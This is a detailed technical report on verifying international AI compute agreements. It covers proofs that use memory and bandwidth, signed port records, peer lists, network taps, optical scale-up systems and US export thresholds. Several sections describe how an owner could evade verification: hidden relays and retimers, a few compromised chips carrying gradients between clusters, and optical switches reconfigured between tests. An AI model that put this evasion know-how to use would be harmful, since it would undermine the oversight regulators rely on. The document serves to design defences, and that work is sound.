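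A verifier can test whether a device has capacity left for other uses if it knows the device's total capacity and can fill it. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes how to do this for computer memory, as part of a system for checking an AI agreement between rival states. The verifier loads random data until no space remains, then asks the device to return random pieces of it before a deadline. If the device returns them all in time, it has no room for anything else. Filling the working memory of a whole pod would take tens of minutes, and filling its solid-state drives would take hours.

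The same idea could work for ports. Under NVIDIA's current specification, a Rubin GPU can send at most 1.5 TB/s over NVLink (revised from 1.8 TB/s). If its declared neighbours receive unpredictable data from it at that rate, it has no NVLink bandwidth left for an undeclared neighbour. But if packet overhead takes up a fifth of the 1.5 TB/s, the verifier cannot account for 0.3 TB/s, which is more than a GPU's network card carries. The proof also covers only the period of the test.

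### Port records, peer lists and disabled ports

Suppose the owner declares that chips A and B have a scale-up link to each other, and that neither has a fast link to any other chip. The verifier can check facts about the chips that would rule out another fast link, instead of testing for one that may not exist. Each chip could sign a record of all its ports or refuse traffic from chips not on an approved list. The manufacturer could also permanently disable unused ports.

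| Measure | Assumption about firmware | Routes outside the scale-up ports |
|---|---|---|
| Signed record of every port | It reports all ports and traffic truthfully | Covered only if the CPU and network cards supply records too |
| Approved list of peers | It enforces the list and accepts only authorised changes | Covered only if the list extends to the CPU and its software |
| Permanently disabled ports | None, if a fuse cuts off the port's circuits directly | Not covered |

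A port record would list each port's state, the identity of the device at the other end and the total number of bytes carried. The total would show whether a link that is idle during a test had been used earlier. The chip would need to keep this total in a counter that can only increase, so that a restart does not erase it. Baker and colleagues suggest fuses or other increment-only memory for keeping a simple count on a chip. Every working link has two ends, so the verifier could check that it appears in two records with matching totals. If A's record shows traffic on 36 NVLink connections and B's record accounts for only 18 of them, the owner has to explain the other 18.

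The closest existing tool is NVIDIA's tool for checking the topology of eight-GPU Hopper systems. But it counts only the devices that the owner's machine lists, so it may miss one that the machine leaves out. NVIDIA also does not let users change the tool's built-in policies, so a regulator would need different software to apply its own rules.

No single device has complete information about a cluster. O'Gara and colleagues point out that a server's CPU has information about its own PCIe and network connections but may have none about the wider cluster, while network cards and switches have information only about their immediate neighbours. The verifier would therefore have to combine records from all of them. Cluster-management software already gives operators more complete information, but O'Gara and colleagues consider it unclear whether such software could enforce limits without making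 tampering easy.

Proposals describe two kinds of peer restriction. In a "fixed set", each chip may connect only to the other chips in its pod. With an "adjustable cap", each chip checks the cryptographic identity of its peers and communicates with up to a specified number of them. Only a trusted body such as a regulator can authorise a change to the cap, and the chips check periodically whether it has changed. Fixed-set proposals also restrict traffic leaving the pod, though according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) no such enforced restriction exists yet.

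A peer list keeps working between tests. If the owner connects an unapproved chip after the verifier has finished, A rejects its traffic. The verifier then only needs evidence that A is running firmware that enforces the list, and attestation can provide this.

A simple form of refusal already exists. Alibaba Cloud describes an "NVLink Firewall" in its confidential-computing servers that blocks other GPUs from directly accessing a GPU's memory. A peer list would have to admit some GPUs and refuse others.

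The verifier also has to check that every chip in a group has a list confined to that group. If A may communicate only with B, but B may also communicate with chip C, then B can pass A's data to C. Someone must be able to update the lists when a chip fails, and O'Gara and colleagues leave open how to do this securely. One option is the guarantee processor that Petrie and Aarne propose, which could accept only updates that the appropriate stakeholders have approved.

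Permanently disabling a port requires the least trust in firmware. The manufacturer could blow a fuse that cuts off the port's transmitter and receiver, and no later software update could restore them. If the fuse only sets a value for the firmware to read, altered firmware could ignore it. But the owner could never use a chip with disabled ports in a system that needs them. In a 72-GPU rack, each GPU may need all its NVLink ports to reach the switches, so the verifier would have to look for spare ports on the switches instead.

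### How far can a verifier trust the firmware?

Port records and peer lists are only as reliable as the firmware that produces or enforces them. Gu and colleagues describe NVIDIA's confidential computing as proprietary, highly complex and hard to inspect. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report listing 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential-computing and related security hardware. Manufacturers can fix some firmware flaws with an update, but they usually cannot repair a flaw in the silicon. Baker and colleagues warn that removing one could mean replacing millions of expensive chips.

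Rival states may not have a technical solution to this problem soon. Cankaya recommends that each state permanently distrust any chip not made in its own country, even after inspecting it. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer could sabotage a chip by changing only the impurities that control the silicon's electrical behaviour. This adds no circuits and is nearly impossible to detect, even with an electron microscope.

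### The route through the host processor

Even if every scale-up port ran trustworthy firmware, the chips could still communicate through PCIe and the CPU, though more slowly. A regulator cannot simply close this route, because the GPU receives its programs and data through it. O'Gara and colleagues suggest deterring its use by increasing PCIe's latency.

Extra latency would slow some kinds of work much more than others. Suppose 72 GPUs send out the gradients of a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each. Each GPU's share is about 28 GB, which takes 0.22 seconds at PCIe's speed of roughly 0.125 TB/s. Adding 100 microseconds of latency would lengthen the transfer by less than 0.1%. The same delay would seriously slow chips that split a single layer between them, because they exchange partial results many times in each training step. For gradients, a limit on the number of bytes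 would be more effective than a delay.

To cover this route, a port record has to include the GPU's connection to the CPU, and the CPU has to supply a signed record of where it sent the data next. Confidential computing provides part of what this would require. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), a GPU in confidential computing mode releases its session keys only after both the GPU and the virtual machine that controls it pass attestation. A regulator could likewise require the CPU to run approved software. That software would still have to load training data and save copies of the model, so the verifier would have to distinguish these transfers from traffic to another GPU.

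The flexHEG proposal could remove the need to list every route, because its guarantee processor would handle all data that enters or leaves the accelerator, over PCIe as well as NVLink. However, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes the hardware as still conceptual.

### How a few compromised chips could join two clusters

Two clusters that each hold a full copy of a model can train it together by averaging their gradients. Each cluster first averages the gradients from its own chips, so it only has to send one set to the other cluster. For the trillion-parameter model, each cluster sends 2 TB per training step, whether it contains 72 chips or 7,200.

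O'Gara and colleagues warn that a few compromised devices could carry this traffic between supposedly separate clusters. If tampering is possible but expensive, a limit on cluster size is therefore much cheaper to defeat than a rule that the owner could break only by compromising every chip. They add that better methods for decentralised training could let clusters work together over slower connections.

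Random checks are a weak defence against this. Cankaya gives the chance of finding at least one compromised device as

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

where p is the fraction of devices that are compromised and n is the number of random checks, assuming that each check always recognises a compromised device. If 1% of devices are compromised, 300 checks will find at least one with 95% probability. But if an owner has compromised only 4 chips out of 10,000, 300 checks have about an 11% chance of finding one. To reach 95%, the verifier would have to check more than half of the chips. It is more practical to monitor every route between the clusters, since the gradients have to cross somewhere.

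### Inspecting the cables

Inspectors can get around the asymmetry because they can see a cable even when it carries no data. To support a claim that a rack has no other fast link, they would have to check every connector on the compute trays, switch trays and network cards, and look for added equipment inside the trays, but they would not have to examine the silicon.

An inspection shows only how the rack was wired on the day of the visit. Cankaya therefore makes physical security a precondition for the whole verification system. The verifier would continuously monitor who enters the data centre, which devices they handle, the building's perimeter, the cabling of the verifier's own equipment, and any suspicious radio or sound emissions from the servers. Inspectors would check other items at random, including anti-tamper seals and whether devices came from their declared makers.

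The system does not have to make cheating impossible. Cankaya assumes that a state would want to keep any violation secret, so it will comply if the probability of detection multiplied by the loss from getting caught exceeds the expected gain from cheating. An undeclared cable would be strong evidence of a violation. A mismatch between two signed records is easier to dismiss as a malfunction, and Cankaya proposes that the two sides agree in advance on how to investigate such cases.

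### What network taps cost and what they miss

A network tap copies the traffic on a cable without interrupting it, so the verifier can later check the copy against the owner's account of what the chips were doing. In a 2026 study published under the name nacicankaya, Cankaya estimates that optical taps on the links between accelerators would cost about 0.2–1.5% of the data centre's total cost. Taps on its connections to the outside world would cost less than 0.01%, because those connections carry far less data. These estimates cover only parts and exclude the physical security needed to stop traffic from bypassing the taps.

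The 0.2% figure is for a unit of 256 GPUs worth about $12 million. Splitters on all 256 optical links leaving the unit feed a switch, which connects one randomly chosen link at a time to a recording device. The parts cost about $25,000 and capture around 0.01% of the traffic. The cost rises if the operator has to replace optical transceivers that are unsuitable for splitters.

Taps are much easier to add to optical fibre than to copper. Fusing two fibres diverts 5% or 10% of the light into the second fibre and lets the rest continue. Copper signals can't be split this way, so a tap has to receive the electrical signal, convert it into bits and send out a new signal. On a 224-gigabit-per-second lane, it also has to compensate for losses of up to 45 decibels, which leave about 1/30,000 of the signal's power. Alternatively, the manufacturer could redesign the NVLink switch to copy some of the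 traffic passing through it. This would add no delay, but nobody else can modify the chip. nacicankaya expects either approach to need at least a year before manufacturing could begin.

Baker and colleagues also think NVLink would be very difficult to tap, because the links carry terabytes per second and their design is proprietary. They think taps between servers would be easier but less informative.

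A tap between racks does not record traffic that stays inside a rack, which in NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks includes all NVLink traffic. Google's TPU pods can contain more than 9,000 accelerators, and nacicankaya warns that an entire frontier training run could take place inside one pod without any of its traffic crossing a tap between pods. Taps between racks could therefore help show that two racks are not exchanging gradients, but not that two chips in the same rack have no direct link.

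Encryption also limits what a tap can reveal. The verifier can still measure how much data passes and when, which may be enough to enforce a bandwidth limit, but it needs the keys to read the data. The owner usually has these keys and can hand them over after a session ends, unless the chips use confidential computing, in which case the hardware may hide the keys even from the owner. Baker and colleagues suggest switching confidential computing off during normal operation if the hardware does not allow limited disclosure of the keys.

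Taps also miss signals that travel outside the cables, such as radio waves from a computer's memory. nacicankaya cites a laboratory demonstration that sent about 1,000 bits per second over 3 metres this way. At that rate, sending one set of gradients for the trillion-parameter model would take about 500 years. Such signals might leak the results of a hidden computation, but they are too slow to replace a fast link.

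An undeclared cable is a much greater risk, because a verifier can tap only the cables it knows about. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose tapping every wire that leaves a data centre. The taps send the verifier only hashes of the traffic, and the owner receives an identical copy to confirm that nothing else has leaked. The design needs no chip that both sides trust, but it assumes that physical monitoring forces all traffic through the taps. The paper leaves the detection of secret communication devices out of scope.

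## What counts as adjacent when links are optical?

Copper scale-up links are only a few metres long, so a timing test can use a threshold that suits a single rack. Optical links can carry the same traffic for hundreds of metres. Google and Huawei use them to build scale-up systems that span many racks, and software in Google's systems can change which chips are neighbours within milliseconds. A verifier of such a system needs different thresholds and a way to tell when evidence of a link is out of date. The definition of adjacency also doesn't clearly cover some pairs of chips in these systems.

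### Why copper links are short

The faster a signal alternates, the more of it a copper cable absorbs. *Accelerating Frontier MoE Training with 3D Integrated Optics* (2025) puts the reach of a plain copper cable at about 1 metre when each lane carries 224 gigabits per second, and projects tens of centimetres at 448. *Co-design of Silicon Microring Modulator beyond 200 Gb/s per Lane* (2026) lists the causes as energy lost in the insulation, interference between neighbouring wires, and reflections where the impedance changes. Electronics in the cable can extend its reach, but nacicankaya still puts the practical limit for copper at 3–5 metres. According to *Scaling Inference Prefill with High-Radix Photonic Interconnects* (2026), copper's short reach effectively confines electrical scale-up systems to one rack of about 72 to 144 GPUs.

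Glass fibre absorbs far less. Single-mode fibre has a core so narrow that light can take only one path through it. By nacicankaya's figures, it loses 0.4 decibels per kilometre, so 100 metres dims the light by less than 1%. A common type of 400-gigabit optical link can span 500 metres.

Designers still prefer copper where it reaches, because optics cost more and can use more power. *TPU v4* (2023), Google's paper on an earlier generation of its chips, reports that an optical link costs more than ten times as much as an electrical one. Converting each bit to light and back also takes energy. At 5 picojoules per bit, a GPU with 14.4 terabits per second of scale-up bandwidth would need 72 watts for its optics, about the same as for copper links. It would need 288 watts at 20 picojoules per bit, which *Accelerating Frontier MoE Training with 3D Integrated Optics* describes as infeasible at higher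 bandwidths.

Most optical links use pluggable transceivers, removable modules that convert electrical signals to light at the edge of a machine. Each signal crosses several inches of circuit board to reach the module. Co-packaged optics move the converter into the same package as the processor or switch chip, which shortens the electrical path to millimetres and removes the need for retimers.

The first large deployment of co-packaged optics for AI does not extend NVLink. *Lambda connects 10,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs with NVIDIA photonics switches* (Rojas, 2026) reported in November 2026 that the cloud company Lambda had installed the technology in Quebec. The switches join 72-GPU racks to one another, so they belong to the scale-out network. According to *Nvidia unveils optical interposer chip prototype for future AI servers* (Rojas, 2026), NVIDIA has also shown a prototype for servers after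 2028 that puts the converter on the layer of silicon beneath the processors.

### Systems in use and systems on roadmaps

Google has the largest optical scale-up systems. In a TPU v4 pod, each rack holds 64 chips linked by copper in a 4 × 4 × 4 cube. Fibres from the six faces of each cube lead to 48 optical circuit switches, which join 64 racks into a system of 4,096 chips (Jouppi and Swing, 2023). Inside each switch, tiny mirrors steer light from one fibre to another. The switches do not decode or store packets (*COUDER*, 2020).

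*Towards Scale-Up Networking* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ironwood, Google's current generation of AI accelerators, scales to 9,216 chips. The chips form a three-dimensional torus, a grid whose opposite faces are joined, so each chip has a direct link to six others. Of the 42 million possible pairs of chips, 27,648 are adjacent, or less than 0.1%. The remaining pairs have to communicate through other chips.

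Huawei's CloudMatrix384 joins 384 accelerators in 48 servers across 16 racks. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes two layers of electrical packet switches. The first layer is inside the servers, and the second fills four racks of its own. The links between the layers have enough capacity for all the servers to communicate at full speed at once. Xu, Su and colleagues class the network as fully optical.

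| System | Status in late 2026 | Chips | Scale-up bandwidth, both ways | Links between racks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Ironwood | In use | 9,216 | About 1.2 TB/s per chip | Fibre, through optical circuit switches |
| Huawei CloudMatrix384 | In use | 384 | Same between servers as within them | Fibre, through packet switches |
| NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 | In production | 72 | 3 TB/s per GPU (3.6 before NVIDIA's autumn revision) | None |
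| AMD Helios | Introduced in July 2026 | 72 | 3.6 TB/s per GPU | None |
| Google TPU 8t | Announced | 9,600 | Twice Ironwood's | Fibre, through optical circuit switches |
| NVIDIA NVL576 | Prototype | 576 | No firm figure | Fibre, between NVLink switches |
| NVIDIA NVL1152 | Planned for 2028 or later | 1,152 | Over 1,000 TB/s per rack | Fibre, between NVLink switches |
| UALink pod | Specification | Up to 1,024 | Depends on the switches | Depends on the design |

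The Ironwood bandwidth is inferred from reports about the next generation of chips. daily.dev's *Our eighth generation TPUs* gives 19.2 terabits per second for the TPU 8i, Google's new chip for running models, which it calls double the previous generation. Tom's Hardware's *Google splits its TPU into two chips for the first time* reports the same doubling for the TPU 8t, the training chip. ServeTheHome's *Google's TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that Google was still preparing this generation when it presented the chips.

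NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks use copper for every NVLink connection. *Nvidia – The Inference Kingdom Expands* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2026) describes NVIDIA's plan to join eight racks of its next GPU, Rubin Ultra, into the 576-GPU NVL576. Copper would remain inside each rack, and co-packaged optics would connect the NVLink switches of different racks. NVIDIA has built a working prototype from older GPUs, according to The Decoder's *With Groq 3 LPX, Nvidia adds dedicated inference hardware to its platform* (2026). An existing 576-GPU configuration also joins eight racks, but over the scale-out network.

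Patel and colleagues expect NVIDIA to make the NVL576 only in low volume, for testing. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (2026) adds that it may also be delayed, though NVIDIA replied only that its roadmap was intact. The following generation, Feynman, is due in 2028, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Fast-Forwarded Co-Packaged Optics Five Years Ahead of Schedule*. Chen (2026) reports in *Nvidia CPO roadmap positions TSMC COUPE for next AI infrastructure wave* that Feynman should raise bandwidth per rack from about 130 TB/s for Blackwell to more than 1,000 TB/s. Its largest version, the NVL1152, would join eight 144-GPU racks. NVIDIA's chief executive has described it as using only co-packaged optics, but Patel and colleagues expect copper to remain inside the racks.

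AMD's Helios keeps all 72 GPUs in one rack. Each GPU has 18 links to separate switch trays, so a message crosses only one switch, according to AMD's *AI Networking Built for Scale* (2026). UALink allows up to 1,024 accelerators and forbids links between switches, which also limits each path to one switch. Xu, Su and colleagues describe UALink's products as still emerging. Connecting 1,024 accelerators with the 4-metre cables described in UALink's first white paper would be difficult, so the largest pods will probably need fibre.

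### Timing a longer link

At 5 nanoseconds (ns) per metre, a 100-metre fibre adds 500 ns each way, or 1 microsecond (µs) to a round trip. In the earlier example, a reply circuit in the port had a round trip of 80 ns over 2 metres, which would rise to 1,060 ns over 100 metres. A verifier with a 100 ns limit for one rack would reject the longer link, even though it carried full scale-up bandwidth.

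With ordinary packets, 100 metres of fibre would raise NVLink's measured round trip from 2.2 to about 3.2 µs, still within the 4 µs threshold that separates it from InfiniBand. A genuine link longer than about 180 metres would exceed that threshold. Beyond about 370 metres, its round trip would take longer than the fastest typical InfiniBand round trip between GPUs, 5.9 µs, so no threshold could separate the two. Additional switches on the path would shorten both distances.

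A higher threshold would accept the longer links but also admit relays. Suppose the verifier accepts any reply from the port circuit within 1,060 ns. An owner who claims that two chips share a 2-metre cable then has 980 ns to spare. A retimer uses 120 ns of that, leaving enough for 86 metres of extra fibre.

The verifier can avoid this by setting an expected time for each link. An inspector would measure every fibre at installation, and the verifier would reject replies more than a few nanoseconds early or late. Short links would keep their tight limits, and a retimer added to a 100-metre link would be detectable unless the owner also removed 12 metres of fibre. That may be possible where installers have left slack or taken a roundabout route. The owner could also substitute hollow-core fibre, in which light travels through air instead of glass. Over 100 metres, this would save about 165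 ns each way, enough to hide two retimers.

A bandwidth challenge needs no such adjustment, because one extra microsecond makes no practical difference to a transfer that takes 15 milliseconds (ms).

### Fibres, retimers and switches

The table shows how the three kinds of check apply to six paths between genuine chips A and B. Each path has 100 metres of fibre. The distance check uses a reply circuit in the port.

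| Path | Distance check | Bandwidth check | Identity check | Adjacent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fibre with nothing in between | 100 m | Full speed | B | Yes |
| Fibre with a retimer | About 112 m | Full speed | B | Yes, if the retimer counts as part of the cable |
| Fibre with an optical amplifier | 100 m | Full speed | B | Yes, if the amplifier counts as part of the cable |
| Fibre through an optical circuit switch | 100 m, plus the path inside the switch | Full speed | B | Yes, until the switch changes |
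| One electrical packet switch | A separate distance from each chip to the switch | Full speed, unless other traffic interferes | B, and the switch if it has a key | Yes |
| Three electrical packet switches | A separate distance for each of four links | Full speed, if the network has enough capacity | B, and every switch with a key | No |

Two chips connected by a plain fibre count as adjacent however long the fibre is, because the definition requires a scale-up link and sets no limit on distance. To know that the chips share a rack, a customer would also need the measured distance.

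The transceivers at each end affect how easily an owner can add a relay. Conventional modules contain a signal processor that works much like a retimer, and a technician can unplug one and insert a modified copy. Co-packaged optics on both chips would leave no removable module, so a relay would have to work on the light in the fibre. NVIDIA plans to put the optics on the NVLink switches, which would leave copper between each GPU and its switch that an owner could still tamper with.

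As with copper, a retimer counts as part of the link if the owner has declared it, and as a relay otherwise. The verifier could include the delay of declared retimers in the expected time. An optical amplifier is harder to notice because it strengthens light without converting it to an electrical signal. A semiconductor amplifier is millimetres long and delays the light by tens of picoseconds, which is far too little for any of the timing tests described here to detect.

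While its mirrors stay still, an optical circuit switch behaves like a piece of fibre. It plays no part in encryption and lengthens the light's path only slightly. According to *TopoOpt* (2022), commercial switches lose 1.5 to 2.7 decibels, or about 30–45% of the light. A receiver could measure this loss, but dirty connectors or a long route through patch panels can cause the same loss.

The mirrors give chips many possible neighbours. In a TPU v4 pod, each optical switch receives two fibres from every rack, one from each of two opposite faces. A chip on one face can therefore connect to the matching chip on the opposite face of any of the 64 racks. Only the 8 chips in the middle of each rack's cube have six copper links, and the other 56 depend on an optical switch for at least one neighbour.

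A weakness of the definition is that it allows only one electrical packet switch between two chips. A message between CloudMatrix384 servers passes through three: one in the first server, one in the second switch layer and one in the destination server. Only pairs of chips in the same server count as adjacent, or 1,344 of the system's 73,536 pairs, even though the other pairs have the same bandwidth available. The NVL576 would have a similar problem, with at least two switches between GPUs in different racks.

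A definition of adjacency that allowed any number of scale-up switches would include all these pairs, but the verifier would have to check more equipment. CloudMatrix384 has 5,376 links between its two layers of switches. A packet could take any of 112 routes through the second layer to another server, so a proof for one pair would have to cover every route or show which one the packets used.

### How long a proof stays valid

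An optical switch can make a proof out of date soon after the chips sign it. An owner who knows when the tests take place can restore the declared connections just before each one and change them again afterwards. Preventing this requires a gap between tests that is shorter than the time needed to switch away and back.

| Method of changing connections | Time per change | Longest gap between scheduled tests |
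|---|---|---|
| Robotic patch panel, which moves fibres mechanically | Several minutes | Twice that |
| Optical switch with mirrors | About 10 ms | 20 ms |
| Optical switch on a silicon chip | Under 300 µs | Under 0.6 ms |
| Research prototypes | Microseconds to nanoseconds | Too short to be practical |

The first two times come from *TopoOpt*. The third comes from Morgan's *Salience Labs Wants To Scale Up AI With Silicon Photonics Optical Switch* (2026) and is for the technology that the start-up Salience Labs probably uses in its new 32-port switch. The prototypes appear in *Efficient Direct-Connect Topologies for Collective Communications* (2022).

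On a 100-metre link, 155 Hancke–Kuhn rounds in each direction take about 330 µs. Running them every 20 ms would take up less than 2% of one lane's time, but running them every 0.6 ms would take up more than half. Tests on a fixed schedule are therefore feasible against today's mirrors but not against much faster switches.

Tests can be less frequent if the owner cannot predict them, because a switch that takes 10 ms to move cannot restore the declared connection during a test that lasts a third of a millisecond. Suppose the chips run one test a minute, at moments they derive from a shared secret. If the owner uses undeclared connections for 1% of the day, the chance that all 1,440 of that day's tests miss them is less than one in a million.

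Very brief connections are harder to catch and can still be useful. An owner might declare two 64-chip Ironwood cubes as separate pods but sometimes join them through the optical switches. Each cube has 96 fibres. If Ironwood's 1.2 TB/s counts both directions, each fibre carries 0.1 TB/s each way, and together they could send the 2 TB of gradients for a trillion-parameter model in about 0.2 seconds. If this happened every 10 seconds, the undeclared connection would be in use 2% of the time, and three hours of random tests would have a 97% chance of detecting it. If the training method needed only one exchange an hour, a full day of tests would have about an 8% chance.

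Genuine ports could close this gap by recording changes. An optical switch interrupts the light when its mirrors move, and the port's hardware could then erase its session key and add one to a counter that never decreases. The two chips would have to authenticate and time each other again before sending more data. A connection to a different chip would also need a new session, which the port would record. The proof would last as long as the connection did. The chips could also exchange short encrypted messages every millisecond and treat a missing one as an interruption, which would stop an owner from keeping a port lit with a dummy transmitter while rerouting the fibre.

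Many of these interruptions would be legitimate. According to ServeTheHome, Google's switches can form a group of chips of any size or shape within a pod for each job, and replace a failed chip with a spare. The verifier would therefore expect a new proof at the start of every job and after every repair, and would compare each change with the owner's job records.

Packet switches can change which chips exchange data, without interrupting the light. Xu, Su and colleagues found that most scale-up networks have a central manager that assigns addresses and programs the switches' forwarding tables. AMD's software can divide the 72 GPUs of a Helios rack into isolated groups. A port's record of lost signals would not show these changes, so the verifier would also need the chips' record of encrypted sessions or a signed copy of the tables.

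### Recording the switch's setting

The controller of an optical circuit switch already has to store which port connects to which. It could sign this map together with the verifier's random number, the time of the last change and a count of all changes. *Throughput-Optimized Networks at Scale* (2026) notes that a connection can join only ports on the same switch. The verifier could therefore check one switch at a time. If the map connects port 12 to port 77, each of the chips on those two fibres should have the other listed in its own records.

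The map alone would not prove much. It lists port numbers, and an owner can swap two fibres without changing any of them. A controller with altered firmware could also sign a false map. The chips' records would expose both tricks if the chips were genuine, because each chip would record which chip it was actually connected to.

That condition is hard to meet in the optical systems now in use. Google designs its TPUs and their optical switches, and Huawei designs the accelerators and packet switches in CloudMatrix384. When either company operates its own system, the owner is also the manufacturer and may have copies of the chips' keys. The verifier therefore needs evidence from outside the chips.

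Fibre makes some of that evidence easier to collect, because inspectors can tap it with passive splitters, which do not work on copper. An inspector could put splitters on the fibres at both sides of an optical switch and compare the signals to learn how the mirrors are actually set, without having to trust the controller. nacicankaya warns that Google's pods are poorly suited to this. Their fibres carry light in both directions at the same wavelength, so a tap needs extra components to separate the two directions, and these lose much of the light. The optical switches already use up much of the loss that the receivers can tolerate.

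## Should a chip rule govern wiring or communication capability?

A rule on wiring limits which chips may have fast links to one another, while a rule on communication capability limits how much data chips can exchange in a given time, regardless of what carries it. Inside a single rack, chips that can exchange data quickly usually have fast links to one another, but in larger systems they may not. In Huawei's CloudMatrix384, for example, most pairs of chips are not adjacent but have the same bandwidth available as adjacent pairs.

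### What each rule would measure

Wiring means which pairs of chips have a scale-up link. A rule could limit how many links each chip has or how many chips the links join into one group, and these limits can be very different. In Google's Ironwood pods, each chip links directly to only six others, but together the links join 9,216 chips.

Capability consists of a rate and a delay. The time needed to deliver a message of n bytes is about

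t = L + n/R

where L is the delay before the first byte arrives and R is the rate in bytes per second. Two GB200 GPUs have a one-way delay of about 1.1 microseconds (half the measured round trip) and a rate of 0.9 TB/s. A kilobyte then takes 1.1 microseconds, nearly all of it delay, and a gigabyte takes 1.1 milliseconds, nearly all of it transfer time. Limiting the rate therefore mainly slows large transfers, while extra delay mainly slows small, frequent ones.

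For a group of chips, the rule would limit the total data that crosses the group's boundary. It would also need to specify an averaging period, because a group that sends 60 GB in one second and nothing for the rest of the minute averages only 1 GB/s over that minute.

### The case for limiting wiring

The argument for a wiring rule has three premises:

1. Developers train large models on chips that exchange data over fast links.
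2. Every cabled link has a physical part that exists whether or not data is passing through it.
3. Inspectors can count these parts and seal them.

If all three are true, a limit on the number of chips connected by fast links would restrict the size of training runs, and inspectors could check compliance without knowing anything about the owner's models or software. The rule would not need revision each time someone invented a new training method.

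A rule that covered only scale-up links would barely affect developers, because they already connect racks through ordinary networking. A Vera Rubin rack, for example, has no scale-up links to other racks, so it would comply with a limit of 72 chips per scale-up network. But its ordinary networking carries 16.2 TB/s in each direction, enough to send the 2 TB of gradients for a trillion-parameter model in about an eighth of a second.

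If a regulator extended the wiring rule to every cable, the rule would also have to limit communication capability. Chips that serve users need some connection to the outside world, so the rule would have to permit at least one cable and specify how much data it may carry.

A strict wiring rule could also hinder harmless work. Large mixture-of-experts models send data between many GPUs even when they are only answering users' questions, so a limit of, say, eight linked chips would slow that work too.

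### The case for limiting capability

A capability rule starts from what training needs:

1. The duration of a training step depends on how fast data moves between chips, and the type of cable makes no other difference.
2. Training a large model across many groups of chips moves far more data between the groups than serving users does.
3. A device at each group's boundary can hold traffic to a level between these two amounts.

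Such a limit would obstruct large training runs and leave inference (running a finished model for users) almost unaffected. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates the bandwidth each needs for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. Its gradients take up 1.34 TB at two bytes each. A group of chips that sends and receives this much every 10 seconds averages about 0.27 TB/s. A 72-GPU group that serves users at 10,000 tokens per second per GPU, at two bytes per token, needs only 1.4 MB/s, almost 200,000 times less.

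The second premise is the most vulnerable because it describes current methods. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model on the results of its own attempts, consists largely of inference. LoRA, another training method, updates only a small fraction of a model's weights and so produces less traffic. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test the limit against either method, and they accept that it may not work. The limit also does not prevent training that fits inside one group.

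The third premise requires the boundary device to handle all the traffic. A bandwidth test cannot rule out other routes, so the verifier would still have to look for them.

### The 600 GB/s threshold

The United States has already tried to limit how fast chips communicate. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence to export to China any chip that had a processing score of at least 4,800 and could transfer at least 600 GB/s in total, counting both directions but excluding transfers to and from ordinary working memory. The processing score is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Exporters had to use the highest value in the manufacturer's manual or brochure for both figures.

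NVIDIA's A100 met both conditions, with 600 GB/s over NVLink alone and a processing score of 4,992. NVIDIA then produced the A800 and H800 for the Chinese market, which were versions of the A100 and H100 with NVLink cut to 400 GB/s. The H800's PCIe connection added about 128 GB/s, for a total of 528 GB/s, so the control did not cover it even though its processing score was nearly 16,000.

The H100's NVLink carries 900 GB/s and the H800's carries 400 GB/s, so a large transfer between two H800s takes 2.25 times as long. Training slows by much less, because chips spend only part of each step waiting for data. If an H100 spent 20% of a step waiting for NVLink, the same step would take 25% longer on an H800 (0.8 + 0.2 × 2.25 = 1.25).

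DeepSeek showed how much a developer could do with these chips. According to its technical report of December 2024, it trained its V3 model, on which R1 is based, on 2,048 H800s. The run took about 2.8 million GPU-hours, or less than two months. To suit the hardware, DeepSeek's engineers wrote software that sent each token to experts on at most four servers and reserved 20 of each GPU's 132 small processors for communication.

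The Bureau of Industry and Security had dropped the interconnect condition more than a year earlier, in October 2023. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the Bureau believed that chips designed to stay under the limit could "provide nearly comparable AI model training capability". Its replacement rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), took effect that November. As Mondaq summarises it, the main control covers a chip with a processing score of at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 if its "performance density" is 5.92 or more. Performance density is roughly the score divided by the chip's area, and the Bureau added it to prevent future workarounds. Export Compliance Daily describes a lower tier that covers some chips with scores between 1,600 and 4,800 at lower densities.

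The failure of the 600 GB/s threshold is good evidence against modest limits on the speed of a single chip, but much weaker evidence against limits on groups of chips. An H800 could still transfer 200 GB/s in each direction, and the threshold did not restrict how many H800s a buyer could connect.

A US executive order of October 2023 came closer to regulating groups of chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes the order's reporting test, which applied to clusters with networking above 100 gigabits per second and more than 10²⁰ operations per second. About 50,000 H100s would reach the computing threshold. The test combined wiring with speed, which may have left a loophole. If the networking threshold applied to each cable separately, an operator could have made one cluster count as two by joining its halves with many slower cables. A new order revoked the reporting requirement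 in January 2025.

### What US export rules measure now

After export rules stopped counting interconnect speed, NVIDIA could sell China the H20, which had much less processing power but the full 900 GB/s of NVLink. The US government stopped this in April 2025 by requiring a licence to export the H20 or any chip that matched its "memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof", according to NVIDIA's disclosure. The government said it was concerned that the chips might end up in a supercomputer in China. In July it signalled that it might allow sales again (Fortune, 2025).

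The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then set new limits for exports to China. The Bureau reviews applications case by case for chips with a processing score below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s, such as NVIDIA's H200. It presumes denial for more powerful chips.

The policy sets no maximum for interconnect bandwidth, but the exporter has to declare it. An independent laboratory in the United States then tests a sample of the chips to confirm that they do not exceed the declared figure. The definition covers all of a chip's inputs and outputs except connections to other chips in the same package, so the very fast link between the two halves of a B200 would not count. Exporters have to include any connection to distant memory in either the memory figure or the interconnect figure.

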